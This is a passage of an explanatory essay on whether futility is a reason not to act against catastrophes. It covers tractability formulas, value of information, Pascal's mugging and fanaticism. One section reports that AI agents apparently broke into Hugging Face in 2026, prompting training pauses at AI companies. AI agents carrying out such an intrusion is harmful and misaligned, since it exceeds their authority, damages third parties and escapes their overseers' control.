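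Climate researchers have found the futility thesis in arguments about climate change. *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli et al., 2020) lists twelve ways in which people accept that climate change is real but justify doing little about it. The researchers drew up a first list from their own knowledge, then refined it using testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and news coverage from four countries. One of their four groups, "surrender", contains the view that large social change is impossible and "doomism", the view that anything people do now is too little, too late. Their example of doomism is a *New Yorker* essay that says "we need to admit that we can't prevent it".

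They did not measure how often people use these arguments or what effect the arguments have, and they grant that many contain partial truths and that people may offer them in good faith. Their example of "change is impossible" comes from a *New York Times* opinion article which called ending carbon emissions within five or ten years "scarcely imaginable, much less feasible". More than five years later, global emissions are higher than when the article appeared, so it was right about the shorter deadline. This does not show that slower cuts are impossible too, but it does show that a statement can be classified as an argument for delay and still contain a correct prediction.

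An oil company may be glad to hear that a climate target is out of reach. That interest affects how much weight to give the company's word, but not whether the target can be met. If its spokesman would call the target hopeless whether or not it was, his statement is no evidence either way, and a listener has to look at the emissions data. The same caution applies to a charity that raises money for prevention, since it has an interest in saying that prevention is possible. Dunn, who admired Hirschman's lifelong "bias for hope", remarked that in itself it was "no more of a cognitive merit than a bias for despair would be".

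### Can anyone slow the development of AI?

Some people who fear advanced AI and some who welcome it agree that nobody can slow it down. Events in 2026 cast some doubt on that claim. In July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found that its AI agents had probably carried out a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, the company then stopped the part of its latest models' training that prepares them for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause after further incidents and, the Associated Press reported, said it would resume training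 only when it was confident of having additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for release in October.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier".

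So a leading AI company will sometimes stop training a model. But the pauses that have ended lasted only weeks, each covered part of one company's work, and OpenAI's came after its systems had already got out of hand. The only commitment Anthropic made unilaterally was to the evaluators. In February, according to Semafor, it had dropped a pledge to halt development if its safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. That condition reflects the common worry that if one company stops, another will carry on. President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported his vow never to "stifle" AI.

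A company can make up two lost weeks of training by the end of the year, so these pauses are poor evidence that anyone can slow the whole field for long. They are better evidence against the argument that action is futile because commercial pressure makes any pause impossible. Someone who relied on that argument now needs a different one, perhaps that pauses will always be too short to matter. Nobody has yet tested that claim with a long pause across several companies.

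The president's refusal does not show that brakes would fail. Like the director of the space agency, he could change his mind. But a programmer with no influence in Washington has to treat the refusal as a given, at least until the policy changes.

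## Does the size of a danger matter if little can be done about it?

The programmer with no influence in Washington may think AI is the greatest danger and still give her spare money to a malaria charity. Even if she thinks the danger can be reduced, she may expect a dollar to do more good against malaria. The argument from futility then becomes a question of how much the size of a danger counts when action against it will probably achieve little.

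A common way to work this out appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. The organisation advises people on careers that do good, and its formula splits the good done by an extra dollar into three factors:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

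The first factor is importance, the second is tractability, and the third is *neglectedness*, the proportional increase in resources from one more dollar. The world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on ending factory farming, so an extra million dollars would increase spending on ending factory farming by a far larger proportion. The formula is true by definition, because everything on the right cancels except the good done and the extra dollar. For the same reason, nobody can learn anything about a particular danger from it without putting in numbers.

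Take the invented danger that has a 40 percent chance of killing a billion people. Removing it would save 400 million lives in expectation, so each 1 percent of the problem is worth 4 million lives. Suppose governments already spend $10 billion on it. The billion-dollar programme is then a 10 percent increase, and its 1 in 1,000 chance of success counts as solving 0.1 percent of the problem. So a 1 percent increase in resources solves 0.01 percent, and each dollar is a hundred-millionth of a 1 percent increase:

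4,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.00000001 = 0.0004 lives per dollar

That is one life for every $2,500, or 400,000 for the whole billion dollars, the same figure as a direct calculation gives.

| Chance that the programme works | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 400,000 | $2,500 |
| 1 in 1 million | 400 | $2.5 million |
| Zero | 0 | No sum is enough |

If the danger threatened all eight billion people alive, the programme would save eight times as many lives in the first two rows and still none in the last. Low tractability therefore reduces the value of acting against a large danger, but only zero tractability eliminates it.

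80,000 Hours converts the factors into scores, with two points for every tenfold difference, so that people can add them instead of multiplying. Its lowest solvability score, 0, means that doubling the effort would solve 0.01 percent of the problem. An unpreventable danger cannot be scored on this scale, because zero has no logarithm. Giving it a score of 0 would treat it as slightly tractable, and a high enough score for importance could then put it at the top of the list.

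Ageing is an important problem that may be intractable. 80,000 Hours says it causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Very few institutes try to prevent its causes, but many scientists think it is very hard to solve. 80,000 Hours considers this difficulty a major reason not to work on ageing now, but one that the problem's size and neglect might outweigh.

### What is a small chance worth to a government?

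Governments do spend $2.5 million to save one life. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.8 million in 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Officials derive such figures from what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death, or from the extra wages they demand to accept a slightly higher one. If each life threatened by the invented danger were valued at $11.8 million, the programme would be worth its cost as long as its chance of success was at least about 1 in 5 million.

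Shulman and Thornley make a similar calculation for real dangers. They propose that the United States spend up to $400 billion over a decade on measures such as prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect this to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation, at about $2.2 million each. Even when they use the lowest official value of a life and discount the benefit steeply because it comes later than the cost, they put the benefit at $646 billion.

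They have little evidence for the 0.1 points. They ask the reader to imagine many worlds consistent with what we know about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points a better estimate. But if the true figure were 0.05, the same cautious calculation would put the benefit at $323 billion, less than the cost. They have better evidence for pandemics because they can use past frequency. A pandemic as bad as COVID-19 happens about once a century and cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the annual risk from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect their pandemic measures to cost.

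The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much of its income a society should give up. In his main case AI has a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction in ten years' time, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. He finds that spending nothing is best when

ξ × T × W < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a full year's national income would eliminate, T is the number of years of spending, and W is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of income. With ξ at one half, T at 10 and W at 0.6, the product of the three is 3, and the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of national income every year. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the product would fall to 0.6 and the best level would be zero.

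Tractability can be above zero and still too low to justify spending anything. The first dollar has to do more good than it would elsewhere, and in Jones's model the alternative is buying ordinary goods for people alive now. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain numbers from ranges he chose. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of income, but it was zero in 33.1 percent of the runs. That share depends on the ranges he chose, so it isn't the probability that spending on AI risk is a waste.

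Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a more sweeping conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They calculate that a society should pay at least 10 percent of its consumption each year, for ever, to make AI completely safe, even on the very low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They infer that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But their calculation assumes that the money would buy complete safety, so it measures only how much the danger matters. It doesn't show that society spends too little on the safety measures that exist, just as a patient's willingness to give everything she owns for a cure doesn't show that she spends too little on existing treatments.

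### How much does tractability differ between problems?

People who accept that one danger is 300 times as important as another sometimes reply that the first may also be 100 times harder to do anything about. Thomas Kwa argued in a 2022 post that this reply is a much stronger claim than it sounds. The EA Forum, a site where effective altruists discuss how to do the most good, lists his post as further reading in its encyclopedia entry *Tractability*.

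Kwa assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem, or adds about the same chance of solving it. His baseline is 10 percent per doubling. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times as tractable, and people rarely find an important problem like that still unsolved. A problem a tenth as tractable would yield 1 percent per doubling, so reaching a 10 percent chance would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. Kwa thinks humanity could do better than that on most problems that can be solved at all, including starting a colony on Mars and settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved claim in mathematics. Most problems that people seriously consider would therefore fall between 1 and 100 percent per doubling, a hundredfold range.

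If $10 billion has already been spent, the invented programme is a 10 percent increase. A 1 in 1,000 chance from that increase equals about 0.7 percent per doubling of spending, just below the bottom of this range. A 1 in a million chance equals 0.0007 percent, less than a thousandth of the bottom figure. Anyone who proposes the one-in-a-million figure has to explain why this danger is so unusual.

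One possible explanation is that the laws of nature rule a solution out, or that nobody has any idea how to begin. The mathematician Richard Hamming remarked that Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although they would have brought money and fame, because nobody had a way of attacking them. Another is that returns may depart from Kwa's curve. Clearing a heap of rubbish, for example, costs about the same per tonne throughout. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have done almost nothing to get COVID-19 vaccines to billions of people, whereas raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a large difference. The eight-month asteroid mission has the same difficulty, since a half-built rocket can't deflect an asteroid.

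Kwa's argument therefore shifts the burden of proof but does not settle any case. Its weakest point is the baseline, which he illustrates with examples but does not derive from a survey of problems. The argument also applies only to problems "that can be solved at all", and a person who calls a catastrophe unpreventable is usually denying that it is one of them.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

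Nobody knows even roughly how much work it would take to make fusion power economical. In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to estimate the chances for such problems. He supposes that each has a threshold: spending below it achieves nothing, and spending that reaches it solves the problem completely. Since we don't know where the threshold is, he suggests spreading our belief evenly over a logarithmic scale. It is then as likely to lie between one and two billion dollars as between two and four billion. If *x* is the smallest sum that might work and *y* the largest, the chance of success by the time total spending reaches *z* is

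log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*)

Suppose the world has spent a billion dollars trying to prevent some catastrophe and has not succeeded. You think there is a 20 percent chance that spending up to a thousand times as much would produce a solution, and an 80 percent chance that a solution would cost more than that or does not exist. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so if the 20 percent is spread evenly across them, each has about a 2 percent chance of success. The first doubling costs another billion dollars and the tenth costs about 500 billion, so the early ones are by far the best value.

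Failure changes these odds less than one might expect. After five unsuccessful doublings, 10 of the original 20 percentage points are gone. The chance that the rest of the range contains a solution is now 10 out of 90, or 11 percent. The chance that the next doubling finds one is 2 out of 90, or 2.2 percent, which is slightly higher than at the start, though that doubling will take twice the resources of the last. After years of failure, the whole effort is less likely to succeed, but it may be wrong to conclude that the next step is less likely to work than the last one was.

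A donor who relies on a single best guess and is sure that the solution costs $30 billion will think the first doubling is worthless, even though it has a 2 percent chance of being enough.

The model has to allow for deadlines when the problem is a catastrophe. If total spending doubles every five years and the danger arrives in fifteen, spending can double only three times, and the chance of success falls from 20 percent to about 6. Some problems also have a known minimum cost. If distributing a vaccine takes ten billion dollars, no discovery will solve the problem for two billion, and the early doublings are useless on their own.

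A reader of the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked how long to practise a levitation spell from *Harry Potter*. The reply was that the model assumes the task is possible. If it may not be, the value of working on it is multiplied by the probability that it is. The follow-up, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014), builds this adjustment into a formula for tractability, *p*/ln(*y*/*z*), where *z* is the amount spent so far and *p* is the chance of a solution before spending reaches *y*.

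Because of the logarithm, even a large error about difficulty changes tractability only modestly. If the solution might take a million times present resources instead of a thousand, ln(*y*/*z*) rises from 6.9 to 13.8, so tractability halves. But if *p* is a thousand times smaller, tractability is a thousand times smaller too. For a perpetual motion machine, Cotton-Barratt says, *p* is so low that nothing else matters. So in debates about preventing a catastrophe, evidence that prevention is impossible deserves much more attention than evidence that it would be expensive.

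Cotton-Barratt tried the method on fusion research, using rough figures of $5 billion for annual spending, $1 trillion for the annual benefit, and a 50 percent chance of success by the time cumulative spending reaches a hundred times its current total. He got $22 of benefit per dollar spent, which he took as a reason to do a more careful calculation with better numbers.

### Finding out whether a danger is preventable

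The chance that a programme works often depends on both whether its method is sound and whether people carry it out well. Suppose the invented programme's method has a 1 in 100 chance of being sound, and a sound method would stop the danger one time in ten. Together these give the original 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that a $10 million study would settle whether the method is sound.

A government that pays for the study first has a 99 percent chance of cancelling the programme and a 1 percent chance of spending the billion dollars on it. Its expected cost is $10 million for the study plus $10 million for the programme, or $20 million. It still saves 400,000 lives in expectation, because it cancels the programme only when the method would have failed anyway. The cost per life falls from $2,500 to $50. If the method had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being sound, making the overall chance 1 in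 a million, the study would cut the cost per life from $2.5 million to about $25,000.

This *value of information* calculation explains why a person can reasonably refuse to fund an effort that looks hopeless but still want to fund research into whether it is hopeless. 80,000 Hours argues that a problem nobody has worked on before could easily turn out to be more solvable than people think, which is a related reason to explore new problems.

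Real studies are seldom conclusive, and a wrong negative result would lead the government to cancel a programme that might have worked. Information also has no value for this purpose if it would not change what anyone does. A study that takes a year cannot help a mission that must launch in eight months, and if the government would fund the programme whatever the study found, the study would only add $10 million to the cost.

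### What else could the effort achieve?

Suppose the malaria charity can save a life for every $5,000. A billion dollars would then save 200,000 people, if the charity could use that much. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the programme would save twice as many in expectation. With a 1 in a million chance, it would save 400, which is 199,600 fewer than the charity. The two would save the same number in expectation if the programme's chance of success were 1 in 2,000.

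The *opportunity cost* of using resources in one way is the value of their best alternative use. The strongest version of the argument from futility appeals to this cost. It does not depend on success being impossible, so finding a small flaw in the case for pessimism does not refute it. A critic can accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, agree that a billion deaths would be appalling, and still argue that the money should go to a charity that would do more good with it.

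However, the critic concludes only that there is more reason to do something else, which is a weaker claim than the original argument's conclusion. The comparison can go the other way if the charity runs out of people to help at $5,000 each, or if someone finds a better programme for reducing the danger. It also relies on expected value, which some philosophers distrust when the chances are tiny.

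Some resources also can't be moved to their best use. The river-town resident with a free afternoon gives up very little, so a small chance of saving the levee may be enough to justify helping. An expert on asteroid orbits might be of no use to a malaria charity. 80,000 Hours says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median, and it advises large groups to spread themselves over several problems. A parliament that rejects a prevention programme may spend the money on roads. The critic has to compare the programme with what the money would actually be spent on, which may not be its best use.

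### Where the formula misleads

A problem's score can change with the way people describe it. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, so "malaria" looks more pressing than "global health", which includes it. Someone who wants an effort to look futile can define the problem broadly. "Stopping climate change" sounds intractable, while "avoiding a tenth of a degree of warming" does not. If people use one definition for all three factors, the differences cancel, because a smaller problem is easier to solve but less important. The error comes from combining the importance of the whole problem with the tractability of a part.

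Multiplying the average size of a danger by the average chance of stopping it can also give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a danger is equally likely to threaten a million people, with a 10 percent chance that we can stop it, or a billion people, with no chance. The average number threatened is about 500 million and the average chance is 5 percent, so multiplying them gives an expected saving of about 25 million lives. The correct figure is half of 10 percent of a million, or 50,000. This matters for catastrophes because the worst versions of a danger may well be those that people can do least about.

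Neglect is also ambiguous. A problem may attract no money because its victims cannot vote, or because everyone who looked into it found nothing useful to do. Only the first reason suggests that an extra dollar would do a lot of good. Much of the useful work on a problem may also come from people working on something else, as most progress on ageing probably does.

80,000 Hours puts limited trust in its own scores. It considers two problems close if their scores differ by three points or less, even though three points represent a factor of about 30. The scores imply that work on some problems is 10,000 times as effective as work on others, but 80,000 Hours does not believe the real differences are that large. If someone has measured what a charity achieves per dollar, there is little reason to prefer an estimate built from three uncertain factors.

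A dispute among effective altruists in 2025 was almost entirely about tractability. Both sides cared about the distant future, but they disagreed about whether to work on reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) or on making the future better if humanity survives. The side favouring work on existential risk opened by arguing that we know its most likely sources and have some ways of reducing it, such as not building the things that cause it. They argued that we have no comparably effective way to improve the centuries that follow, and that most attempts might do good in some possible futures and harm in others. They acknowledged that work on improving the future is more neglected, which could offset part of the difference.

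One reply listed movements that improved the future, including the abolition of slavery, votes for women and the campaign for free HIV treatment. The participants largely agreed that these succeeded by changing particular laws and customs in their own time, and argued mainly about how much credit protest deserves. The examples are good evidence that reformers can achieve lasting change, but weaker evidence that anyone can deliberately shape the world several centuries ahead, because abolitionists could check their progress by seeing whether people were still enslaved.

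The worry about doing harm is also more serious than a low score for tractability, because an effort as likely to backfire as to succeed gains nothing on average, however large the future is. If the odds of success are 51 to 49, the expected gain is 2 percent of the amount at stake. The people who favoured survival did not show that the odds were exactly even, and those who wanted to improve the future did not show whether success or harm was more likely.

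## Is a very small chance of success reason enough to act?

With a billion dollars, the malaria charity would save 200,000 people. The programme against the invented danger would save 400,000 in expectation, but it has only a 1 in 2,500 chance of saving anyone, because the danger has to strike (40 percent) and the programme then has to stop it (1 in 1,000). A government that picks the programme will almost certainly save no one and let 200,000 people die whom the charity would have saved.

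The expected value rule still favours the programme, because it counts a 1 in 2,500 chance of saving a billion people as worth 400,000 lives. *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives a simpler case. Charity A saves one person for certain, and Charity B has a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000. B saves ten people in expectation, so the rule favours B, even though there is a 99 percent chance that B saves nobody. Many people can accept that, but the rule works the same way however small the chance becomes, so a one in a trillion chance of saving ten trillion people is also worth ten lives.

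### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates this feature of the rule with a story about a robbery. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had named the problem two years earlier. A mugger who has forgotten his gun stops Blaise Pascal in an alley and asks for his wallet, promising to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal refuses, thinking there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man will keep his word, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal replies that the man is much less likely to have that much money.

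The mugger then claims to have magical powers that let him grant any finite number of extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will use them as promised at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion in return, so Pascal can expect to gain 100 happy days for the one he gives up. He hands over the wallet because he maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on the total value of happy days.

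Pascal's answer about the money suggests that bigger promises are less believable. If the probability that the mugger will deliver falls at least as fast as the promise grows, he gains nothing by raising his offer. But Pascal would need some reason to think that it falls that fast for every promise, and few people can tell a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion from one a hundred times smaller. He could also say that some other stranger is just as likely to reward him for keeping his wallet, so the two possibilities cancel. That is a good answer to a far-fetched story, but it fails once there is real evidence on one side. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) uses this weakness. Its mugger, who wants a pint of beer in a pub, relies on plausible facts about humanity's future and on the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it.

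### The devil's offers

In decision theory, *fanaticism* is roughly the view that, for any certain good and any probability above zero, there is a finite prize so large that having that probability of winning it is better than the certain good (Wilkinson 2022, *In Defense of Fanaticism*). Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, extends the view to disasters, so that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. A fanatic would therefore make a large sacrifice to reduce the chance of a big enough catastrophe very slightly.

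Expected value theory implies fanaticism if there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that giving up expected value is not enough to avoid fanaticism. In their story, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

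| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Every swap looks like a bargain, but someone who accepts all 50,000 has traded a certain year for near-certain death that night.

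There are three ways to respond. The first is to accept a *timid* theory, on which you should refuse to swap at some point, even though the next ticket offers vastly more at almost the same odds. The second is to accept a *reckless* theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, and on which you should take every swap. The third is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. This means denying that "better than" is transitive, so A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

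Beckstead and Thomas set the last option aside and find serious problems with both of the others. To argue against timidity, they imagine a mechanism that has a 10 percent chance of being switched on, in which case it will save 1,000 people. A redesign would save 10,000, except that one time in a hundred it would fail and save only 999. That is plainly an improvement. The next redesign would save 100,000, or 998 if it failed. After a thousand such improvements, the mechanism, if switched on, would save an astronomical number of people 99 times in a hundred and nobody the other time. A timid theory may imply that this final version is no better than the original, because the chance of saving anyone has dropped from 10 percent to 9.9.

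The most natural way to be timid is to hold that value has a ceiling, so that further happy years eventually add almost nothing. For catastrophes, the equivalent is a floor, below which further deaths or suffering hardly make things worse. Beckstead and Thomas find the floor even harder to believe than the ceiling, since another year of a bad life does not seem less bad because many others came before it. A ceiling also makes the value of helping people now depend on how well things went in remote galaxies, because these may already have brought the universe close to its limit. Someone who accepts a ceiling may also still have to favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a Utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the official history hides terrible suffering. If the official history is true, the world is already near the ceiling, so a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing.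 It may then be better to choose a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the official history is false.

Recklessness has its own difficulties. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite and the gamble is worth more than any prize it can pay. Suppose you hold one ticket for this gamble and could swap it for another. The two tickets are equally good beforehand, but whatever yours pays, you will wish you had the other one. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory either has a version of this problem or violates an even more obvious principle. Given some weak assumptions, a reckless person must also prefer any chance at all of an infinite reward to any finite good.

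### Wilkinson's defence

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. His main example is a choice between spending $2,000 to save one person from malaria for certain and giving the money to research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is a minuscule chance that the research would allow infinitely many blissful lives, but only with this donation. Intuitively, he favors saving the person, but he points out that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, many people considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and in another, many would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of catastrophic loss. These results are good evidence that people underrate chances of 1 percent, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to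 ignore a chance of 1 in 10^100, one of the figures he considers for the research.

Wilkinson also argues that multiplying all the stakes by the same number should not change which option is better. If saving one person for certain is better than some gamble, saving two for certain must be better than the same gamble with its prizes doubled. Someone who accepts this and rejects fanaticism has to hold that, somewhere on the scale of probabilities, a chance of a trivial benefit is at least as good as an imperceptibly lower chance of an enormous one. A critic can deny the premise, because a person might reasonably become more cautious as the stakes rise. *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (Bottomley and Williamson, 2024) continued the dispute in *Ethics*, the journal that published Wilkinson's article.

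Wilkinson's most surprising argument relies on events that nobody can affect. Suppose you would rather save one person for certain than take a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving any number, however large. You are also unsure how much happiness and misery there was in the Indus Valley civilisation, which ended around 1300 BC, so you are unsure how good the world's history will be in total. For any target total, the certain rescue makes the difference between missing and reaching it only if everything else falls short by less than one life. The gamble can make the difference whenever everything else falls short, if it pays off. If your uncertainty is spread widely enough, the chance of falling short by less than one life is under a thousandth of the chance of falling short at all. A gamble with a big enough prize then gives you a better chance of reaching the target than the certain rescue does, whatever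 the target is.

An option that gives a better chance of reaching every target must be better overall. Even people who reject expected value usually accept this principle, called stochastic dominance. So you should take the gamble as long as you are unsure about the Indus Valley. But if archaeologists settled the matter, you would go back to preferring the certain rescue, whatever they found. Wilkinson thinks it deeply irrational to hold a judgement that you know you would reverse whatever you learned.

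The argument is ingenious, but fanatics have a similar problem. Someone with a St Petersburg ticket knows that she will want to trade her winnings, whatever they are, for a second ticket, yet she has no reason to trade one ticket for the other now. If a foreseeable change of mind is a sign of irrationality, it counts against both sides.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, because people who maximise expected value can end up, needlessly and with high probability, "poor and on death's door". The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli had made the same suggestion in a letter of 1714.

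One of Monton's reasons is that we only live once. Maximising expected value is a good policy for a gambler who places so many bets that her winnings come close to the average, but nobody lives long enough to average out bets at 1 in 10 quadrillion. Wilkinson finds this persuasive for choices about one's own life but less so for moral choices, because how well the world goes depends on very many people's decisions, and their long shots can average out even if one person's cannot. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues along similar lines that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximise expected value throughout a long series of choices.

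The lower the odds, the longer the series has to be. If 10,000 programmes against separate dangers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the chance that all would fail would be about 1 in 22,000. If each had the mugger's odds, the chance that even one would work would be 1 in a trillion. Averaging also helps less against a danger that could kill everyone, because after one such failure there are no more attempts.

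Anyone who wants to ignore tiny probabilities has to set a threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set his at 1 in 10,000. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game that causes trouble for any threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,000, and a computer picks a whole number between −1 and 9,998 at random and pays you that many dollars. You lose at most a dollar and win about $5,000 on average. But each of the 10,000 outcomes has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so a person who ignores every outcome below the threshold has none left to consider.

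Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the best and worst outcomes whose probabilities together fall below the line, except to break ties. This handles Pruss's game, but the rule still changes abruptly at the line. Saving 10^80 lives with a probability just below it is no better than saving one life with a probability just above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule either gives verdicts as fanatical as those it was meant to avoid or leads to circular preferences. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that people who exclude unlikely possibilities become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. They also become indifferent between risking a bad outcome and running the same risk of a far worse one, which is a serious defect for anyone concerned with catastrophes.

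Small chances also add up. If each car journey carried a 1 in 5 million chance of death, a driver who ignored risks below a cut-off of one in a million would never wear a seat belt, yet over 50,000 journeys her risk of death would be about 1 in 100. She could avoid this by applying the cut-off to a lifetime of driving instead of to each journey. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* similarly argues that seat belts are sensible because they reduce this overall risk, so the example does not show that we should make arbitrary sacrifices for a one in a million chance of a very large payoff. But a defender of the cut-off then has to say which acts to group together, and she can often get the answer she wants by changing the grouping.

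The same happens when many people each make a small contribution. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) argues that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine the case for prioritising the far future. One argument she answers is that any one person's chance of preventing a catastrophe is negligible. If a million donors each apply a probability cut-off to their own gift, they may all refuse to fund a programme whose chance of success is well above that cut-off.

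### Whose chance is it?

Arguments about tiny probabilities often go wrong because people mix up three quantities. Suppose a million donors each give $1,000 to fund the billion-dollar programme.

| Question | Answer in the invented case |
|---|---|
| How likely is it that the catastrophe will not happen? | 60 percent without the programme, 60.04 percent with it |
| How much does the whole programme add? | 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,500 |
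| How much does one donor add, on average? | 1 in 2.5 billion |

Critics can quote the last figure to make the programme look like Pascal's mugging, and fundraisers may prefer the first. Neither figure is enough for a government to decide whether to pay for the programme. The government would be paying for the 0.04 points, and it would be wrong to credit the programme with the 60 percent chance that nothing would have happened anyway.

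A person can also be almost certain of disaster and still have more than a tiny chance of making a difference. If a catastrophe is 99 percent likely and a programme would make it 98 percent likely, the world will probably be lost either way. But the programme lowers the risk by a full percentage point, 25 times as much as the invented one does.

Multiplying the donor's 1 in 2.5 billion by a billion lives gives 0.4 of a life, which is her share of the total if the gifts count equally. Whether she may think of her gift this way is a question about joint action, which would arise even if the programme were certain to work.

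### How small is 1 in 1,000?

A family whose house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down each year will probably pay for fire insurance all their lives and never make a claim. People don't regard this as falling for Pascal's mugging. European Union rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive losses expected only once in 200 years. Dutch engineers long designed the sea defences of the most populous part of the Netherlands to withstand a storm expected once in 10,000 years. Airliner makers must show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft has a chance of about one in a billion per hour of flight. In all these cases, people pay for protection they are unlikely to need.

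So a 1 in 1,000 chance is ordinary. The mugger's odds are ten trillion times worse, and most of the paradoxes depend on chances at least that small. Even the programme's overall chance of saving anyone, 1 in 2,500, is above Buffon's cut-off, so a government could reject fanaticism and still pay for the programme.

The comparison with insurance is weak in one respect, however, because the programme's chance of success is much harder to estimate. Insurers know how often houses burn from records of millions of houses, and engineers can test aircraft parts until they break. No such records or tests exist for an untried programme against a danger that has never struck. A critic may well be right to doubt the figure of 1 in 1,000, but she is questioning an estimate and doesn't need a new theory of rational choice to do so. If the true chance is low enough, a government can reject the programme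 as poor value.

### The wish to make a difference

Some people who accept the arithmetic would still choose the malaria charity, because they dread spending their money or careers on something that turns out to make no difference. This is a kind of risk aversion about their own effect on the world, not about how well the world goes. This aversion is a reason not to fund prevention, whereas a strong aversion to terrible outcomes is an extra reason to fund it, just as it is a reason for a homeowner to buy insurance.

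Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill criticise this attitude in *On the Desire to Make a Difference* (2022). They argue that true benevolence is a desire for the world to be better, and that people who are cautious about the difference they each make can together produce a worse result by the standard they all care about. Suppose 1,000 donors each choose between charities A and B, either saving one person for certain or taking a separate 1 percent chance of saving 1,000. If they all choose the certain rescue because each wants to be sure of making a difference, they save 1,000 people in total. If they all take the gamble, they save 10,000 on average, and they do worse only if every gamble fails, a chance of about 1 in 23,000.

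The result depends on the gambles being separate. If the 1,000 donors all support one programme, it works or fails for all of them together, so pooling their money does not make them less likely to end up with nothing. Efforts against a single catastrophe are usually like this, so the argument applies better to people working on many different dangers.

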